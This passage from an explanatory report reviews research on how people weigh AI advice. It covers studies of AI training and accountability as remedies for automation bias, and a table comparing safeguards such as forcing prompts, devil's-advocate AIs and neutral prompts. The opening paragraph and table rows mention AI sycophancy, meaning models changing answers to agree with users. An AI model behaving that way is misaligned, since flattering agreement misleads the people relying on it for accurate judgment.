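The experiment with swapped labels in OLMo 3's training data showed that developers can also train models to agree with users less. But a model that never changes its answer when users disagree will also reject valid corrections, so developers need to test for that too. The benefit to users is less certain, because the evidence that an objective chatbot makes them doubt themselves more often was borderline.

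### Training and accountability

There is little evidence that teaching people about AI reduces the problem. AI education did not clearly improve the West Point cadets' decisions. The lesson in writing prompts did not clearly improve the consultants' decisions either, and may have made them worse.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias by 1996, with two groups of participants (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*). In a later experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable for either.

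In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, making some professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, so this doesn't show that an organisation can produce the same behaviour by demanding it.

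In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a task closer to combat. They tried to identify targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. This suggests that accountability helped people cope with a poor aid, but it doesn't show whether accountable people also reject more good advice from a reliable one.

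Accountability can also strengthen the belief it is meant to test. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, describes "policy bolstering", in which people who must justify a decision favour their own group's preferred way of deciding. In an advertising agency, researchers may defend the numbers while the creative department defends its instincts. An intelligence officer who answers to a general known to expect a northern attack has a reason to look for evidence of one, and an AI will supply it quickly. He would have less reason if he were accountable for the accuracy of his forecasts to someone with no stake in the plan.

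### The safeguards compared

In the last column, "no" means that the tests described here did not use serving commanders or senior executives.

| Safeguard | Bias addressed | Evidence | Cost or risk | Tested on leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI | Anchoring, automation bias | People accept fewer wrong outputs, but experts may also use less good advice | Takes time; may harden the first view | No; radiologists |
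| Read original sources before the AI summary | Anchoring | The summary has less influence; effect on accuracy unknown | More reading | No; online participants |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Anchoring, refusal to accept correction | More accurate than AI advice in ten sets of data, though it accepts more of the AI's mistakes | A second judge in 22% to 49% of cases; misses shared errors | No; doctors and the public |
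| Explanations | Distrust of correct advice | Mixed; they can reinforce existing beliefs or increase acceptance of bad advice | May discourage checking | No; Israeli military personnel, employment counsellors and the public |
| Access to the evidence | Automation bias | People use it heavily, but the test had no group without it | More reading; the selection may be one-sided | No; online participants |
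| Forcing prompts | Automation bias | People follow fewer wrong suggestions, with no overall gain in accuracy | Delay; probably some loss of good advice | No; online participants |
| Evidence for and against each option | Automation bias, confirmation bias | One positive test and one with no benefit | Slower in one test; some loss of good advice | No; online participants |
| AI devil's advocate | Automation bias, confirmation bias | Some benefit in group decisions; weak evidence that it corrects a person's own belief | People may see it as biased or ignore it | No |
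| Structured comparison of hypotheses | Confirmation bias | No gain in accuracy among trained analysts | Training and staff time | No; intelligence analysts |
| Neutral prompts | Sycophancy, narrow search | Removing the user's opinion removes one source of error; little evidence on final decisions | Users must hold back their view | No |
| Models trained to agree less | Sycophancy | Large changes in models, uncertain effects on people | May resist valid corrections | No |
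| Training in AI | Automation bias, algorithm aversion | Weak and inconsistent | Training time; may increase trust too much | No; cadets and junior consultants |
| Accountability | Automation bias | Reduced students' errors; no significant effect when imposed on pilots | May lead people to defend what their group or superior prefers | No; students and pilots |
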